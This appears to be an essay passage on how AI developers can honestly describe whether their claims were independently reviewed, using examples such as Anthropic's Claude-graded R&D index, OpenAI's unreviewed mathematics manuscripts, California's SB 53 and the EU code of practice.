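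### Five borderline cases

Usually somebody has done some checking that falls short of a full independent review, and the builder has to decide what they can truthfully call it.

A second team in the same company may have better methods than an outsider and much better access, but it still works for the builder. The builder can say that "a separate internal team repeated the test", and should add whether that team reports to the people who want the release. Calling the result "independently verified" would be false. "Independent internal team" might be defensible under IEEE's definitions, but most readers will remember only the word "independent".

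A second run of the same model has the same gaps in knowledge as the first, even if it is told to "review independently". The builder can truthfully write that "a new session of the same model, which could not see the first conversation, reported no errors", and should name the model. Readers who see only "a second reviewer found no errors" will assume the reviewer was a person.

If outside testers examined a system but their findings are unpublished, an independent review may well have taken place, so the builder would be wrong to deny it. The builder can name the testers, the version they tested and the dates, and state that the findings are not public. If it adds that the testers "raised no serious concerns", readers have to rely on the builder's own summary of the testers' judgement. Accountants have a remedy for this. When a listed company plans to name an accountant in a document containing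 accounts she has not audited or reviewed, she asks it to remove her name, or to mark the accounts as unaudited and state that she gives no opinion. Outside testers' contracts could give them the same right.

If an outside firm tested only an earlier version of an AI system, the developer can disclose that test and say that no outside testing has happened since. For example, it could write, "An outside firm tested the version of 3 May. We have since changed the filters, and nobody outside the company has tested the released version." Similarly, when a company prints last year's audited figures beside this year's unaudited ones, the accountant can give the date and type of last year's opinion and add that she has done no auditing since. If the developer mentions only the May test, readers may assume that its results apply to the released version. That would have been a real risk with GPT-5.5,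 because the AI Security Institute could not properly test its final safeguards.

A builder that has planned an independent review but not yet had one should say "No independent review has taken place." It may then name the firm and the starting date. A plan is evidence that the builder is willing to be reviewed, which has some value, but it isn't evidence about the model. If the date passes, the builder should correct the statement, because an outdated claim such as "a review is under way" can stay on a web page for a long time.

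### Wording for three situations

Suppose the builder of the coding agent wants to publish its count of no straying in 300 jobs. If nobody but the original team has looked at the result, it could write:

> No independent review of this result took place. The team that built the agent designed the 300 jobs, ran them and marked the transcripts, and nobody else has checked the marking.

If the company has checked its own work:

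> No independent review of this result took place. A second team in our company marked all 300 transcripts again and found one case that the first team had missed, so we now report one. Both teams answer to the head of product. We also had a new session of the model behind the agent mark the transcripts, and it found no cases.

And if an outsider has checked part of it:

> An outside firm reviewed 60 of our 300 transcripts, which it chose at random, and agreed with our marking of all 60. We paid its usual fee. The firm did not run the agent or see our logs of internal use, and it has not examined the version we released on 4 March. No independent review of these took place.

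None of the three ends with "we are not aware of any problems", which would be negative assurance. The second also shows why self-review is worth describing separately, since the review found a missed case and led to a change in the published number.

The third version lets readers work out how strong the evidence from the partial review is. If 13 of the 300 transcripts had contained straying that the builder missed, a random sample of 60 would include none of them about 5 per cent of the time. The firm's agreement therefore makes a much higher count unlikely, but is compatible with a true rate of 4 per cent. Readers could not do this calculation if the builder had picked the 60 transcripts itself.

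A statement that no independent review took place should appear beside the claim it applies to, every time the claim is repeated. The PCAOB wants every page of unaudited accounts marked as unaudited. System cards could similarly add a column to each table of results showing who produced each figure and who checked it. Otherwise, if an outside firm tested three results on biological weapons, for example, readers might assume it also checked 40 others in the same document.

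### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" is level 4 on a scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy), and means that the AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 3, the AI does large parts of the task under close direction, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

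Anthropic built the index by drawing about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, including Slack messages, and sorting them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI they used. A separate Claude grader assigned the levels, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

Claude gathered the evidence about Claude's work, and another copy of Claude graded it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic listed the use of AI to evaluate AI-generated work among the method's weaknesses, along with the lack of any standard methodology. Compared with the model wording above, this is a decent disclosure of self-review.

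The figure is sensitive to how the grader marks borderline tasks. Anthropic put more than 90 per cent of the work at level 3 or above, and most of that was at level 3, just below "leads". Suppose the grader's only mistake was to promote one in ten level 3 tasks to level 4. The true share would then be about 19 per cent, since adding a tenth of the remaining 71 per cent gives about 26. A grader that was too strict would make the figure too low. Outsiders could estimate either error by rating a few hundred randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's marks, though they would need access to internal messages. Work that left no written trace would be harder to find, because a sample drawn from records can't include it.

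METR's November investigation estimated the speed of progress, whereas the index measures the share of tasks that Claude leads. METR had benchmark scores for unreleased models, estimates of their progress and interviews with researchers, and a co-founder of Anthropic wrote that it had full independence to reach its own conclusions (ETV Bharat). It estimated that the pace had doubled, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times (thezvi, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). This makes a large role for AI more believable, but it doesn't confirm the index's figure of 26 per cent, because Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks and add little speed if those tasks were the easy ones.

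### OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released. It warned that results without a formal proof, which a computer can check step by step, might contain problems. About 42 per cent of the main results had such a proof, written in the language Lean. OpenAI called the collection raw research data rather than polished papers, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

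The warning proved accurate almost immediately. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that on 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, because of a sign error in one of them, and revised 14 others. Those 17 are 2.4 per cent of the total, and more may need changes, because mathematicians are unlikely to have read the rest by then. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but is mainly concerned about the proofs that nobody has checked in Lean.

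OpenAI's warning covers errors in the proofs, but the release involves several other claims. A Lean proof is unusually good evidence because anyone can rerun the check without trusting OpenAI. The check shows that the conclusion follows from the premises as written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that this formal statement matches the one in the manuscript. The check also does not establish that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes. It provides no evidence for OpenAI's statement to *Scientific American* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. Sutherland advises treating that statement as unverified until people can use the model and repeat the results.

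He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve. The company posed about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of related results. A group may contain several manuscripts about one discovery, so readers can't calculate a success rate from these numbers.

OpenAI consulted a panel of mathematicians about how to release the work. It had formed the panel itself, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. The panel did not confirm the results, although Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* described them as "confirmed" by the panel. According to Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026), the panel gave advice on publishing and said it did not endorse testing advanced problems on private models that other scientists can't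 use. It asked companies to stop such testing. A builder that mentions its advisers should therefore also say what they did not do, for instance "The panel advised us on publication and did not check the proofs."

OpenAI's staff had been much less careful a year earlier. In October 2025 one of its managers announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten unsolved problems from a list associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. In fact, it had found the solutions in existing papers. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. Anyone who had to write "We have not asked a specialist whether these problems were still unsolved" would probably have asked one before making the announcement.

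### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that build the most computationally demanding models. When they release a new model of this kind, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. They may lawfully report that there were none. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

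Stating that no independent review took place removes an ambiguity in system cards. If a card describes only the builder's own tests, readers can't tell whether nobody outside tested the model or somebody did but could not publish. SB 53's duty to report third-party involvement covers only catastrophic risk, so it wouldn't require Anthropic to say who checked its index or OpenAI to say who checked its proofs.

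The European Union's code of practice goes further, committing builders that sign it to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate a model for serious, large-scale risks, with two exceptions. A builder may do without them if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the builder looked early and could not find anyone suitable, for example after a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. It must justify using either exception in its report to the EU's AI Office.

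The second exception is reasonable, given how few evaluators exist, but a builder could also fail to find one because it offered terms that nobody competent would accept. The AI Office would need to see the terms to notice this. The public might never learn of the justification, because builders have to publish only a summary of the report, and only where that is necessary to deal with the risks.

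Illinois will require audits starting in 2028. California's new register of AI auditors should help readers look up a named auditor, but an entry won't show whether a particular model was audited. A company that signed the voluntary White House accord and then used no outside auditor or evaluator would be breaking a public promise but not the law.

### Whether candour costs the builder

Asking builders to disclose that no independent review took place could reward those who keep quiet. Suppose two builders sell similar agents and neither has had an independent review. One says so in the first line of its system card, and the other doesn't mention the subject. A nervous customer may well choose the second.

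Customers could conclude that silent builders had nothing to announce only if every builder that had passed a review announced it. Some don't, for instance because a contract keeps the findings confidential. Suppose 30 of 100 builders have had a model reviewed, and ten of those 30 don't mention it. If the other 70 are silent as well, a silent builder has a one in eight chance of having had a review, while a builder that admits to having had none has no chance. The admission therefore makes a builder look slightly worse than silence would, even to careful readers, and the difference is larger among readers who never wonder why a model card doesn't mention outside testing.

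Experience in accountancy suggests that the penalty for admitting there was no independent review is tolerable when everybody has to use the same words. Small companies still use compiled accounts, which openly give no assurance, because they cost less than an audit and are enough for some lenders. The bankers who wanted accountants to give their reasons were not asking for fewer admissions. A small builder with a low-risk product could likewise explain that it had made only a minor update or that no evaluator was available. It should have to give all its reasons, as accountants do, so that it can't give only the flattering one.

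OpenAI's mathematics release drew a different objection. Even when work is honestly labelled as unreviewed, publishing it can leave other people to do the checking. The Association for Human Mathematics complained that publishing more than 700 files at once was a demonstration of power rather than scholarship. Specialists now have to find the mistakes in their own time, and OpenAI's promise to pay for workshops covers only part of that work. A builder that publishes this much unreviewed work could reduce the burden by releasing the formally checked results first, or by paying specialists to check a random sample of the rest and publishing the error rate.

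The disclosure is unfair to candid builders mainly because it is optional. SB 53 already requires it of the largest builders for the worst risks. Customers could require it elsewhere without new legislation. A bank or hospital buying an agent can ask every bidder, "Who outside your company has checked this claim, and what did they examine?", and treat a blank answer as "nobody".
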